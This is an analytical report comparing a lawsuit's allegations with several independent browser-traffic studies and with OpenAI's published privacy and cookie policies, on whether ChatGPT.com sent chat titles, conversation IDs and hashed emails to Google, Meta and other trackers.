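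The researchers' entry for ChatGPT does not include the hashed email that Google allegedly received or the Secure-3PSID cookie with the Google profile ID, both of which appear in the complaint. The researchers were looking for hashed emails and report them for Perplexity and Grok, so they would presumably have listed one for ChatGPT if they had seen it. This counts somewhat against the allegation, but a difference in date, country or type of login could also explain it. The cookie's absence means much less, because a browser has that cookie only if someone has logged in to Google on it, and researchers often test with a fresh browser.

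### Domains that ChatGPT's page was allowed to contact

The researchers found one sign of Meta on ChatGPT.com, in the site's Content-Security-Policy, a list of the domains that a web page may contact. A server can send this list with a page, and the browser then blocks any attempt by a script to load code from an unlisted domain or send data to one. Website owners use such lists mainly to limit the damage if an attacker inserts a malicious script into a page.

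ChatGPT's policy permitted advertising and analytics domains belonging to Facebook, TikTok, Google, LinkedIn, Bing and Reddit. The researchers write that they observed none of these in use. (They can't have meant to include Google Analytics, so they were presumably thinking of the advertising domains.)

Listing a domain in a site's policy doesn't make browsers contact it. Suppose the owner of Alder Teas plans to advertise on TikTok, and her developer adds TikTok's domain to the shop's policy. If she drops the plan before anyone installs TikTok's tracking code, the policy will still permit TikTok, but the shop's site will never have made a visitor's browser contact it. A domain can also stay on the list for years after a company removes the tracker that needed it. And a company may use one policy for many pages when only a few of them, such as those selling subscriptions, contain the tracker.

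The researchers therefore go too far when they write that the policy confirms that "the tracking infrastructure is in place". It shows only that someone at OpenAI allowed these trackers, probably because the company had used them, was using them somewhere on the site or intended to. The policy does give Couture some limited help, because if it had left out Facebook, a normal browser would have blocked the request in her lawyers' screenshot, and OpenAI could have asked how they produced it.

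The researchers suggest several explanations, not all equally good, for why they saw no such requests. The trackers might depend on the user's account type, location or experiment group, or OpenAI might do the tracking from its own servers.

Location is probably the best of these explanations. The researchers work in Madrid, while the lawyers' screenshots show times in Eastern Daylight Time. European law generally requires consent before a site stores or reads advertising cookies, so many companies run different code in Europe and the United States. OpenAI's advertising business also varied by country. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI ran an advertising pilot for free users in the United States in early 2026. Showing ads inside ChatGPT is different from tracking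 its visitors for Meta, but the pilot would have given OpenAI a reason to treat American free users differently. However, European consent rules can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers accepted cookies in some of their tests and still saw nothing go to Facebook.

An A/B test is also plausible, since companies often give a random share of their users a different version of a site. If OpenAI had loaded the Meta Pixel for one user in twenty, there would have been about a 60% chance that none of ten randomly assigned test accounts received it.

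Account type is a weaker explanation because the researchers had already tested guests, free users and subscribers. The accounts would have to differ in some other way, such as their age or whether an employer paid for them.

Server-side forwarding, in which OpenAI's servers would pass the data on, can explain how Meta might receive data without appearing in a capture. But it can't explain why the policy includes Facebook, because the policy restricts only the browser, and OpenAI's servers could contact Facebook even if the policy didn't include it. It also doesn't match the complaint's main example, in which the browser sends the title to Meta with Facebook's cookies.

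The researchers found signs of server-side forwarding on Claude. The browser downloaded a configuration file listing eleven advertising and analytics services to which Anthropic's servers were set to forward events once a user accepted cookies. The researchers report no similar file for ChatGPT. The lack of one is only weak evidence that OpenAI forwarded nothing, because a company doesn't have to send its server settings to users' browsers.

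If most of the researchers' ChatGPT tests took place before 13 April, OpenAI could have added the Pixel, or turned it back on, before the lawyers made their recording on 28 April. The researchers don't mention this simpler possibility.

### What a conversation URL gives away

The researchers found that, by default, only the owner of a ChatGPT conversation could open its URL, whether the owner was a guest or an account holder. Google therefore couldn't use a conversation URL to read the chat unless the user had chosen to share it.

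Someone at Google who opened the URL of a ChatGPT conversation would not see the chat, because OpenAI's server checks for ChatGPT's own cookies, which the user's browser doesn't send to Google. On Grok, anyone with the link could open a chat by default, so a tracker that received a Grok URL could have read the entire conversation.

The text of a ChatGPT conversation URL also reveals little. It contains only an ID, whereas Perplexity's URLs contained roughly the first 30 characters of the user's question. Benson (2026), in *Extracting Timestamps from ChatGPT IDs*, gives the example 69d14837-c894-83e8-be51-203e72906522. OpenAI doesn't document the format, but he inferred from examples that IDs created since mid-2024 include the time the chat began. The first eight characters of his example, read as a hexadecimal count of seconds since 1970, give 17:19:51 UTC on 4 April 2026. From an ID like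 this, Google could tell when a chat the user opened had begun, but not what the chat contained.

The ID could be more useful for recognising people, because each chat has its own ID and normally only one person can open it. If the same conversation URL arrived from a laptop at work and a phone at home, Google could infer that both belonged to the same user, even if neither browser sent a cookie. The researchers reported no evidence that Google made such inferences.

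Of the title and URL that Google received from ChatGPT, the title was usually more sensitive. The researchers emphasize URLs more, calling them the "core risk" because a leaked URL can expose the conversation. It does on Grok and did for Perplexity's guest chats, but a ChatGPT URL doesn't expose a chat that the user hasn't shared.

### Claims about all four chatbots

The LeakyLM page has a public Q&A in which one answer describes what happened to people's data if they had used any of the four chatbots while logged in. That answer doesn't match the researchers' own entry for ChatGPT.

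| | Answer for users of all four chatbots | Entry for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected | Anyone logged in | Free users who were logged in |
| Data sent | Conversation URLs, and potentially identifying data such as hashed emails and advertising cookies | Conversation URL and page title |
| Recipients | Third parties including Meta, Google and TikTok | Google Analytics |
| Private or incognito mode | Made no difference | Not mentioned |

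A ChatGPT subscriber who read only the answer would wrongly conclude that the researchers had caught OpenAI sending subscribers' data to Meta and TikTok. The answer also doesn't mention page titles, the most revealing data the researchers did find on ChatGPT. Another answer, on whether refusing cookies helps, discusses Claude and Grok but omits ChatGPT, where refusing didn't stop the request to Google.

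IMDEA Networks' press release, *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), has a similar problem. It lists ChatGPT first among four products that use "different types of trackers from Meta, Google, TikTok and other companies". Each of those trackers appeared on at least one of the four, but a reader would naturally assume that ChatGPT used several. In the same release, the researcher Narseo Vallina Rodríguez warns that in "some cases" having a link is enough to read a chat. His colleague Guillermo Suárez-Tangil then names Grok and Perplexity, so a careful reader could work out that the warning doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

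In *LeakyLM*, a Substack post subtitled "Your AI Assistant Is (Not) Leaking Your Conversations", the programmer and blogger ndurner criticised the researchers for presenting their results more dramatically than their best evidence allowed. The post mainly argues that it is misleading to include ChatGPT and Claude under a claim about leaked conversations, because a leaked URL could expose the content of a chat only on Grok and in some configurations of Perplexity. In ndurner's view, ChatGPT and Claude have a more limited privacy problem, in which outside companies receive addresses, topics and identifiers but can't read the chats.

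This criticism is right about the URLs but less convincing about titles. A title summarizes the conversation, so sharing one like "Disclosing Epilepsy at Work" exposes much of what the user would want kept private, even if nobody else can open the chat. ndurner also describes ChatGPT and Claude together, in a list that includes email addresses, advertising cookies, Meta and TikTok. The researchers reported most of that list for Claude alone, so their findings on ChatGPT were even more limited than ndurner suggested.

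The researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence of trackers reading conversations. They argue that there is still a risk, because the trackers have received the links and could use them to do so. The link to an unshared ChatGPT conversation doesn't let a tracker read it, so the remaining concern is what Google could do with the titles, which a browser capture can't show. The researchers recorded Google Analytics receiving the topics of chats, but they didn't investigate whether Google used them for advertising, as Couture alleges.

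### A second round of tests in May

The team then tested nine chatbots, adding the three it had left out as well as DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Oliveira and colleagues describe the results in a manuscript dated 16 September 2026. All of these experiments took place in Spain in May, according to Rijo (2026) in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. The researchers used Chrome and asked questions about a medical condition. They again varied the cookie choice and account type, and also tested shared chats. They analysed each combination only once because pilot runs had given the same results each time.

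This time, ChatGPT doesn't seem to have sent titles to a third party. Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* and MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026) both name Grok, Gemini and Le Chat as the services that did. Cornelißen also counts three such services, and reports that ChatGPT's website sent the conversation ID to Datadog. Datadog sells tools for monitoring software performance, so it is a less obvious recipient of advertising data than Google or Meta. Zahn includes ChatGPT among five services that sent links to chats. He may be describing the same transmission, since anyone who has the ID can reconstruct the URL.

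OpenAI may have changed its website between the two rounds, though this is only a guess. It had reason to in early May, when the researchers published their first results and Saje Lim sued a day later. Perplexity had stopped sending conversation URLs to Meta three days after a similar lawsuit. If the site behaved differently for different users, a single run of each combination could have missed the titles while OpenAI was still sending them to Google for other people. If OpenAI did stop in May, that would limit how long the practice lasted but would not contradict the earlier captures.

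Zahn reports that the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium has accepted the paper for publication in July 2027, and that the researchers still have no evidence that recipients read chats.

The researchers don't announce any change by OpenAI on the LeakyLM page. Their template for announcing that a company has removed a tracker has blanks where the names should go. The page's timeline records that the researchers notified xAI and had received no response, but it lists no notice to OpenAI or reply from it. Oliveira and colleagues write more generally that they notified the affected providers and the authorities.

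Cornelißen reports that Spain's data protection authority cited the research on 27 May and asked for the subject to go before the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities. He also reports that OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, and that the researchers leave open whether their work influenced this change.

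## What two studies of many chatbots found

The researchers in Madrid saw the titles of ChatGPT chats go to Google but not to Meta. Two American teams tested ChatGPT at around the same time, each as one of many sites. A team at the University of California, Davis saw no topic reach any outside company. A team at Stony Brook University in New York saw titles go to Meta, the part of Couture's claim that the Madrid tests had not supported.

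### Twenty chatbots and one prompt

For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened a new account with each of 20 chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me", and recorded the traffic until the reply was complete. They chose this prompt because it concerns health and implies a location. They used Chrome because it lacks the tracking protection of Safari and Firefox, so the results would show what each site tried to send. PPC Land dates the first version of the paper to 30 April 2026, two days after Couture's lawyers recorded the Super Bowl chat.

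Tracking scripts often compress or encode what they send, so a plain search for the word "pregnancy" could miss it. The researchers therefore unpacked the requests before searching them for the prompt, words from it, the chat's title, URL and ID, and the account holder's name and email address. They also searched for these items in other forms, including the outputs of eleven hash functions. For an account registered to test@example.com, they would have found both the address itself and a hash of it beginning 973dfe463ec8.

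Seventeen of the 20 sites shared information with at least one third party. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai. Google owns Gemini and Meta owns Meta AI, so data from those two sites could reach a large advertising company without going to a third party.

The worst cases were Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, which sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay tool. Clarity records what appears on a page, such as a chatbot conversation, so that the site's owner can replay the visit later. It received the full prompt from all three sites, along with parts of the replies, such as ChatOn's advice that pharmacies like CVS and Walgreens sell pregnancy tests. Microsoft's own Copilot also used Clarity, but the researchers found no readable conversation text in its requests. ChatGPT did not use Clarity.

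Fifteen chatbots, including ChatGPT, sent third parties a conversation's URL or ID. The researchers write at one point that all fifteen sent the URL, but their table lists only ten that did. It lists ChatGPT and four others as sending only the ID. One of those four is Gemini, which contacted no third parties according to the same paper, so the correct total may be fourteen.

### ChatGPT's entries in the table

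| Item | Where it appeared in ChatGPT's traffic |
|---|---|
| Email address | A header and a cookie |
| Name | A header and a cookie |
| IP address and browser details, in the body of a request | Not seen |
| The full prompt | Not seen |
| Words from the prompt | Not seen |
| Conversation URL | Not seen |
| Chat ID | The address of a request |

The last four rows cover only data that went to third parties. So Jazlan and colleagues saw no outside company receive the prompt or even the word "pregnancy". They probably recorded no title leaving the site either, because a title for this chat would almost certainly have contained one of the words they searched for. This appears to conflict with the lawyers' screenshots from the same month.

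The rows for email address and name are easy to misread because they also count data that went only to the chatbot's own company. If ChatGPT.com keeps a user's name and email address in one of its own cookies, the browser will send them back to ChatGPT.com in the header of each request, which would produce these entries. The browser wouldn't attach that cookie to a request to Google.

The researchers generally name any outside company that received a user's email address. On Claude and Mistral, for example, Intercom's customer-support widget sent the user's name and email address to Intercom as soon as the page loaded, even if the user never opened the widget. Perplexity sent a hashed email to Singular, an advertising analytics company. The researchers name no outside recipient of ChatGPT users' details, so the ChatGPT entries are probably about OpenAI receiving information it already had.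 Those entries shouldn't count as support for Couture's claim about hashed emails.

The findings are also weak evidence against the claim. The plaintiff's lawyers allege that Google receives the hash when someone creates an account or logs in. The researchers recorded only from when the chat page loaded until the reply ended, so they may have missed both moments.

The researchers don't identify who received the chat ID from ChatGPT. My best guess is Datadog, a performance-monitoring company, because the Madrid team's later tests reportedly found that ChatGPT's website sent it conversation IDs. An ID would not reveal the chat's topic.

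The results for Meta's `_fbp` cookie are less helpful to Couture. Her lawyers allege that OpenAI used this cookie for every visitor, but the researchers saw six chatbots send it to Meta, and ChatGPT wasn't one of them. A single session can't disprove that the Pixel was on the site, but it makes the claim about every visitor harder to believe.

### Analytics requests to OpenAI's own domain

ChatGPT's traffic also contained requests to addresses beginning with chatgpt.com/ces/, with fields associated with Datadog and Statsig. Statsig makes software for testing product changes on groups of users. (OpenAI agreed to buy it in September 2025.) Jazlan and colleagues count the requests as first-party because the browser sent them to ChatGPT's own domain.

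That rule is reasonable, but it only identifies the first server that receives the data. If many of Alder Teas' customers block requests to Google, the shop's developer could have the customers' browsers send the analytics data to alderteas.example/stats instead, and have the shop's server pass it on to Google. A capture would then list only requests to Alder Teas, and a blocker that uses a list of tracker domains would let them through.

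The requests to chatgpt.com/ces/ might be the first half of a similar arrangement with Datadog. OpenAI might just as well be collecting the data in another company's format and keeping it. The browser's traffic would look the same in both cases.

The researchers mention no fields belonging to Meta or Google in these requests. The requests do prove that OpenAI collected analytics through its own domain, so forwarding data from its servers would not have been technically difficult, but they contain no sign that OpenAI forwarded chat topics to advertising companies.

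### Temporary chats

Seven of the chatbots, including ChatGPT, had a private mode, which ChatGPT calls a temporary chat. When the researchers repeated their prompt in these modes, they saw no content or identifying information go to any third party. ChatGPT and four other sites still sent requests to third parties. Across the five sites, the only recipients were Datadog, Google and the map supplier Mapbox.

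On the study's web page, Jazlan and colleagues say that private modes "dramatically reduce" tracking. They compare 178 pairings of a chatbot with an outside domain in normal chats with 13 in private ones. This exaggerates the difference because the 178 pairings come from all 20 chatbots, while the 13 come from the seven with a private mode. (The web page gives ten, but the paper lists seven.) The researchers also started recording each private session only after opening it, so they missed the initial loading of the site, when many trackers run.

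Using a temporary chat improved ChatGPT's result only slightly, because the normal chat hadn't sent any words from the prompt to third parties. Among the content items, the only change was that the chat ID no longer reached a third party. Temporary chats may well prevent titles from leaking, since a chat that never appears in the user's history hardly needs a title, but this test couldn't show it. The notices that users see when they open private chats mainly cover storage, training and personalisation, so users have no promise about trackers to rely on.

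### Longer sessions on 42 chatbots

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, published in October 2026 ahead of a security conference the following year, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) argue that a test with one prompt is too short. Tracking scripts react to events, such as a page view or a click, and a chat has no title until after the user's first prompt. A researcher who stops recording when the reply is complete may stop before any event has triggered a script to read the title.

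Working from the eastern United States, the researchers tested 42 chatbots between 6 and 20 May 2026. Twenty-five were general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and 17 were for health, law or education. On each general-purpose site, they created a free account if the site required one, asked about the weather in a city, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and then switched between the two chats. They started every session in a clean browser and accepted any cookie notice. Where a site allowed registration by email, they ran the session once with a Gmail address and once with an address on their own mail server.

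Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 sent conversation titles to trackers, and four of those also sent the user's exact prompt. Google and Meta were the main recipients. Each received titles or prompts from eight of the sites, Google in about 230 requests and Meta in about 55. The number of sites is more useful than the number of requests, which is inflated by a few sites that send very many. You.com alone sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the prompt each time the researchers submitted one.

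To find out what triggered these requests, the researchers retested nine of the chatbots in a modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. The modified version logs each time a script reads something from the page. They tried five actions separately: submitting a prompt, moving to another chat, deleting a chat, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button.

Six of the nine sites sent the title or the prompt to a tracker as soon as the researchers submitted a prompt. All nine sent the title when the researchers moved to another chat. A test that ended with the chatbot's reply would not have detected QuillBot, Manus or ChatOn sending either one.

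When a user moves between chats, the tracking script treats the change as a new page view and reads the page title again. Google Analytics reads it from a standard property of the page, and Meta's script reads the text of the page's title element. Both scripts would do the same on a shop's website, so OpenAI could have leaked chat titles just by installing them.

ChatGPT wasn't one of the nine, however. By the time of this part of the research, OpenAI had removed the trackers that collected conversation titles, so the researchers couldn't tell which action had caused ChatGPT's titles to be sent.

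### Titles to Meta and email addresses to Google

In the main round of tests, Meta received conversation titles from ChatGPT, and Google received the email address the researchers had registered with. Bekos and colleagues did not find ChatGPT sending the exact prompt to any tracker.

This matches two allegations in Couture's complaint. It is also much better evidence about Meta than the site's list of permitted domains, which was all the Madrid team had found. The researchers counted email addresses whether they were readable, encoded or hashed, so their result supports the allegation that Google could recognise the user's email address, but doesn't by itself confirm that the address was hashed.

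Testing began on 6 May, so at least one title went to Meta after the Madrid team had published its web page on 4 May and Saje Lim had sued OpenAI on 5 May.

Couture's lawyers allege that Google received chat topics as well as hashed emails, but the researchers list Meta as the only recipient of ChatGPT's titles. They therefore group ChatGPT with Character.AI and QuillBot, which also sent the title and the email address to different companies. On eight of the 13 sites that leaked titles, a single company received both the title and the email address.

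The researchers counted a ChatGPT title as connected to a person only if the same company also received an email address. Meta could make the connection without one if the request included the `c_user` cookie, which contains the user's Facebook ID. The researchers' clean browser had no such cookie, but the browser of a logged-in Facebook user could have sent it.

Only the lawyers have recorded a ChatGPT title and a Facebook ID going to Meta together. But once an independent team has seen the title go to Meta, little more evidence is needed that the ID goes with it, because that is how cookies ordinarily work.

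The reviewers who accepted the paper were concerned that it relied on few sessions, and the researchers ran only one for each type of email address. This seriously weakens any claim about how often titles leaked, but it matters much less for the claim that ChatGPT's titles reached Meta at all, since one request is enough to establish that.

### When OpenAI removed the trackers

The researchers do not say exactly when OpenAI removed the trackers, but they write that it happened after their main tests of ChatGPT and before their tests in the modified browser. They also write that they made all their measurements between 6 and 20 May. If those dates cover both sets of tests, as the wording suggests, OpenAI removed the trackers within that period. Couture sued on 13 May, midway through it.

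Before submitting the paper, they also confirmed that the trackers were gone. This is stronger evidence of a change in May than the Madrid team's later failure to see any titles, which could have had other causes. OpenAI's reasons are still unknown. It may have been responding to two lawsuits and a critical web page, but companies also change tracking code for commercial reasons.

The removal concerns the trackers that received conversation titles. The researchers don't say whether Google stopped receiving email addresses.

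### Why captures of ChatGPT disagree

Five sets of captures are now relevant to the allegations. Only the UC Davis capture and the Madrid team's later tests match on all three items in the table below, and neither team reported any of the three.

| Capture | Time and place | Title to Google | Title to Meta | Email to Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid team, earlier tests | April or early May, Madrid | Yes | Not seen | Not reported |
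| UC Davis | Probably April, probably United States | Not seen | Not seen | Not reported |
| Couture's lawyers | 28 April, US Eastern time | Yes | Yes | Yes, hashed |
| Stony Brook | 6 to 20 May, eastern United States | Not seen | Yes | Yes |
| Madrid team, later tests | May, Spain | Not seen | Not seen | Not reported |

Independent researchers have confirmed each of the three transmissions at least once, but only the lawyers recorded all three. The captures probably don't contradict one another, because a site of ChatGPT.com's size is unlikely to have behaved the same way for every user every day.

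The short session is probably the main reason the UC Davis team saw no titles. Their Grok results support this, since they saw no words from the prompt go to a third party, while both other teams saw Grok's titles go to Google. But the short session can't explain everything they missed. They also found no prompt words going from DeepSeek to third parties, although Bekos and colleagues saw DeepSeek send the title as soon as they submitted a prompt.

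The country where each test was run could explain most of the results for Meta. Neither round of tests in Spain found titles going to Meta, while the lawyers and the Stony Brook team, both apparently in the eastern United States, did. The UC Davis team doesn't say where it ran its tests, but a reply recommending CVS and Walgreens suggests an American location, so its result needs another explanation, such as the short session. Nobody has published results from running the same test in both countries on the same day.

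A change over time would explain the results for Google, but a difference in country can't. The Madrid team saw titles go to Google in its earlier tests and apparently not in its later ones, and the Stony Brook team didn't see them at all. OpenAI might have stopped titles from reaching Google shortly after 4 May, when the Madrid team named Google Analytics in public, and removed Meta's code a little later. That sequence fits every result in the table, but it is conjecture except for the later removal of Meta's code, which has direct support.

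OpenAI may also have loaded the trackers for only some users as part of an experiment. The Stony Brook results make a very small experiment unlikely. If one American account in 20 had received the Pixel at random, the chance that at least one of the team's two accounts would have it was about 10%. If half of all accounts had received it, that chance was 75%, and the single UC Davis account would have missed it half the time. (The lawyers' capture can't go into this calculation, because they could have kept testing until they found something.)

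Bekos and colleagues recorded at least 12 times as many leaks from ChatGPT with the Gmail account as with the other one. They caution that one session with each account isn't enough to confirm that the email address had an effect. A random experiment or a change to the site between the two sessions could produce the same gap.

Consent matters more to the lawsuit than to explaining why the captures disagree. In the Madrid team's earlier tests, accepting cookies was not enough to make the Pixel run. But the Stony Brook team accepted every notice it saw, so the best independent evidence about Meta comes from users who had agreed to tracking, at least by clicking a button. Jazlan and colleagues state on the UC Davis study's web page that they didn't evaluate consent. No published test shows what an American user who refused cookies on ChatGPT.com would have sent to Meta.

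In the Madrid tests, titles went to Google from free accounts but not from paid ones. Account tier does little to explain why the Madrid and Stony Brook results differ, however, since both teams recorded titles leaving free accounts. The Stony Brook team tested no paid accounts, so it is unknown whether American subscribers' titles went to Meta.

The choice of browser probably explains even less. The UC Davis team used Chrome, as did the Madrid team in its later tests, so they would not have lost titles to Safari's or Firefox's built-in blocking. The Facebook and Google logins stored in the browser matter more, and they are enough to explain why the lawyers listed more cookies than any of the researchers did.

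The lawyers and the Stony Brook team both saw the browser send titles to Meta. Server-side forwarding could hide a transmission from all five captures, but it would explain the negative results only if OpenAI used the browser for some users and its servers for others. Companies sometimes use both methods, but no one has published evidence that OpenAI did so with Meta.

### What a search of the traffic can miss

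Both studies' searches could miss data that left the browser. Bekos and colleagues looked for the whole title or the whole prompt, so they would not have counted "Dentist Recommendations in Midtown" if a tracker had shortened it to "Dentist Recommendations". The UC Davis team searched for single words, which would have caught the shortened title but not a category, such as "dental care", that a site had assigned to the chat.

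If OpenAI had added a secret string to the address before hashing it, none of the eleven formulas would have produced a match. Google couldn't have matched the hash to an account either, unless OpenAI had shared the secret.

Forwarding between servers is harder to investigate from outside. Meta shows account holders a list of businesses that have sent it information about their activity, which can include data sent from a company's servers. A tester with a Facebook account could use ChatGPT and then check whether OpenAI appeared on the list. An entry would show that Meta had received something and linked it to the account, but the tester would still need OpenAI's or Meta's records to learn whether it was a chat title.

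## What OpenAI's published policies say about tracking

OpenAI describes its use of trackers in a privacy policy, a cookie policy and several help pages. It tells users that it gives advertising companies cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed emails, but not conversations. OpenAI therefore acknowledges sharing identifiers, which is one of the practices Couture complains about. Neither policy mentions that the title of a chat could go to another company.

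### Changes to the privacy policy in 2026

OpenAI rewrote the relevant part of its US privacy policy on 30 April, thirteen days before Couture sued. Earlier versions referred to "vendors and service providers" as recipients of personal data, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. The new version added "marketing partners", and OpenAI told users that it would promote its products to them on other companies' websites and apps. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* compares the new version with a copy from earlier in April and describes this as the biggest change.

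Couture's lawyers recorded the Super Bowl chat on 28 April, two days before OpenAI changed its privacy policy. If Meta received a chat title that evening, the policy didn't yet mention marketing partners, although OpenAI's separate cookie policy may already have listed Meta's cookies. Couture also alleges conduct since 2025, and the new wording was in force for only the last two weeks before she sued.

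| Version | Main change relevant to tracking |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI may receive data from advertisers, to measure ads shown to users of its Free and Go plans |
| 30 April 2026 | OpenAI shares limited information with marketing partners |
| 18 May 2026 | People who aren't logged in can also opt out through ChatGPT's settings |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI collects the "ads history and interests" of Free and Go users |

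The February entry comes from Wigington Intelligence's blog post *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, documents the April change in its *Change record* (2026) and also documents the May change. The May change came five days after Couture sued, but it only gave people a second way to reach an existing opt-out.

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, a history of the document, records a smaller edit on 2 May, when OpenAI added that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. That commitment covers OpenAI's own use of the data, not what Meta or Google might infer from a title about epilepsy.

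The passage on marketing partners is identical in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) of 18 May and the version that OpenAI published on 10 September. In both, OpenAI says that some of these partners "may receive information through cookies and similar technologies". Cornelißen's report that OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers on 15 August is therefore probably about the European policy.

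### Google and Meta in the cookie policy

OpenAI's *Cookie policy* currently lists these Google and Meta cookies for chatgpt.com:

| Company | Cookies | Category | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | `g_state` | Necessary | Service functionality |
| Google | `_gcl_au`, `_gcl_aw`, `IDE`, `ANID`, `NID`, `gclid`, `GBRAID`, `WBRAID` | Marketing performance | Marketing measurement |
| Meta | `API`, `fbclid`, `_fbp`, `_fbc`, `fr`, `datr`, `wd`, `sb` | Marketing performance | Marketing measurement |

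The only one of these cookies that OpenAI calls necessary is `g_state`, which Google uses for its sign-in prompt. So by OpenAI's description, ChatGPT.com doesn't need any of Meta's cookies to work.

OpenAI's cookie list includes two of the cookies in Couture's complaint, `_fbp` and `fr`, but omits the two that would identify a logged-in person most directly, Meta's `c_user` and Google's Secure-3PSID. OpenAI may have left them out because people get them by logging in to Facebook or Google, not by visiting ChatGPT. A user who read the whole list still wouldn't learn that Meta could receive their Facebook ID in readable form.

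Meta's `API` entry is odd because an API is a channel through which programs exchange data, not a cookie. OpenAI says it uses the word "cookies" to include pixels and the "sharing of device IDs and other identifiers via APIs". The entry might therefore refer to Meta's Conversions API, which receives data from a company's servers. If so, OpenAI has disclosed server-side forwarding that none of the browser captures could have detected. The entry is too brief to confirm this, and it gives no reason to think that chat titles were sent that way.

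The list has changed since the lawsuit, and the evidence for May is secondhand. The post by p4sc4l, written by ChatGPT, mentions Google Analytics and Meta "cookies or APIs" in the policy. CookieYes' *How ChatGPT uses cookies* and CookieScript's *Step-by-step help to master cookie compliance*, both from sellers of cookie-consent software, also name Google Analytics' `_ga` as an analytics cookie on chatgpt.com. CookieScript is a weak source because it also writes that ChatGPT sets no marketing cookies of its own.

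By 16 August, the only analytics cookie listed in OpenAI's policy was its own `__obi`, according to a copy from that date on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms (*Cookie Policy*, 2026). A later, undated copy on OpenAI's Korean site, *쿠키 정책*, also lists this cookie. The current version of the policy has an analytics heading with no cookies under it, which may be an oversight.

OpenAI probably stopped using Google Analytics on ChatGPT.com between May and August. That would fit the May captures, in which apparently no page titles went to Google. The list isn't proof, because Google Analytics can send a page title without setting a cookie. In August, the marketing list covered LinkedIn, Google, Reddit, TikTok, Meta and Bing. OpenAI has since added Snapchat and Impact, a company that runs affiliate marketing.

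The cookie policy is hard to reconcile with one result from the Madrid study, in which Google Analytics received chat titles even after the researchers refused cookies. OpenAI writes that users can't disable necessary cookies, which implies that they can refuse the others wherever the law gives them a choice. OpenAI could argue that it used Google's consent mode, so a refusal did stop the cookies. However, its own definition of "cookies" weakens that defence because it includes pixels and similar code, so a user who refuses cookies has refused those too.

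Refusing also has no effect on Datadog, the reported recipient of conversation IDs. OpenAI classes Datadog's cookie as necessary, for error reporting.

### Service providers and marketing partners

OpenAI's privacy policy defines personal data to include "Content", which covers users' prompts. OpenAI may disclose personal data to vendors and service providers, including hosting companies, customer support firms and providers of "web analytics services". Users can therefore learn from the policy that an analytics company could handle their prompts, but only by combining two of its sections.

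The terms for marketing partners are different:

| | Service providers | Marketing partners |
|---|---|---|
| What they may receive | Personal data, which can include prompts | "Limited information" |
| Purpose | Running OpenAI's services | Promoting OpenAI elsewhere and measuring the results |
| Limit on their use | Only on OpenAI's instructions | None stated |
| Opt-out | None specific to them | Yes |

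The policy doesn't define "limited information", but OpenAI's help page *How We Promote OpenAI on Third-Party Properties* gives examples. OpenAI shares cookie IDs, IP addresses, and hashed email addresses and phone numbers with "social networks and large advertising platforms". It also shares some commercial and browsing information, such as whether someone signed up for the free plan or visited a page about a particular product. It does not share conversations or uploaded files with these partners.

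On the same page, OpenAI writes that the identifiers "don't show your real life identity", but also that partners can use them to find a user's account on their own sites. When Facebook matches an account this way, it usually knows the account holder's name.

The privacy policy is less clear than the help page. One sentence lists marketing partners, along with vendors and service providers, as recipients of "Personal Data", which taken literally would include prompts. Readers can learn that OpenAI means something narrower only from the later phrase "limited information" or from the help page.

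Whether a company is a service provider or a marketing partner makes a large difference to Couture's allegation. Suppose Google received the title "Disclosing Epilepsy at Work". As a service provider, Google could count the visit and report it to OpenAI, but it couldn't use the title for its own advertising. As a marketing partner, it could match the visitor to a Google account, but OpenAI had told users that such partners don't get conversations. OpenAI didn't tell users in either case that Google might use the topics of their chats to target advertisements, which is what Couture alleges.

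Google could belong to both categories because it supplies an analytics product and runs an advertising business. OpenAI doesn't state in the policies which terms applied to Google Analytics, and OpenAI's contract and account settings would be better evidence than either policy. Meta looks like a marketing partner because OpenAI gives marketing as the purpose of every Meta cookie on its list. The promise about conversations should therefore apply to Meta.

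MediaPost reported that OpenAI's lawyers base their consent argument on what the policies say about prompts. That argument accurately describes the terms for service providers, but not so well those for marketing partners.

Much then depends on whether a chat title is part of a conversation. OpenAI defines Content as what a user provides as input, but its own software writes the title. A page title is also "browsing information", so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI shared the title of a page and kept the conversation private. Most users would probably disagree if the title revealed their diagnosis. OpenAI's example of browsing information is a visit to a page about one of its products, which wouldn't lead them to expect chat titles to be shared.

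### What each control stops

OpenAI offers several privacy controls, and some of the best known have nothing to do with Meta or Google.

| Control | What OpenAI says it does |
|---|---|
| Cookie Preferences | Lets users choose which cookies to allow in one browser, in some regions |
| Marketing Privacy | Blocks sharing for targeted advertising, for the whole account or, if the user isn't logged in, for one browser |
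| Global Privacy Control | Opts the user out of the same sharing through a signal from the browser |
| Advertising controls | Limit the data used to personalise ads inside ChatGPT, for Free and Go users |
| Temporary Chat | Keeps a chat out of the user's history and out of model training |
| Training setting | Stops OpenAI from using the user's content to train models |

American users may not have a choice about cookies. The choices OpenAI offers depend on "applicable law", according to its policy, and on the user's region, according to its help page *How can I change my cookie settings?*. Users who have a choice must make it separately in each browser.

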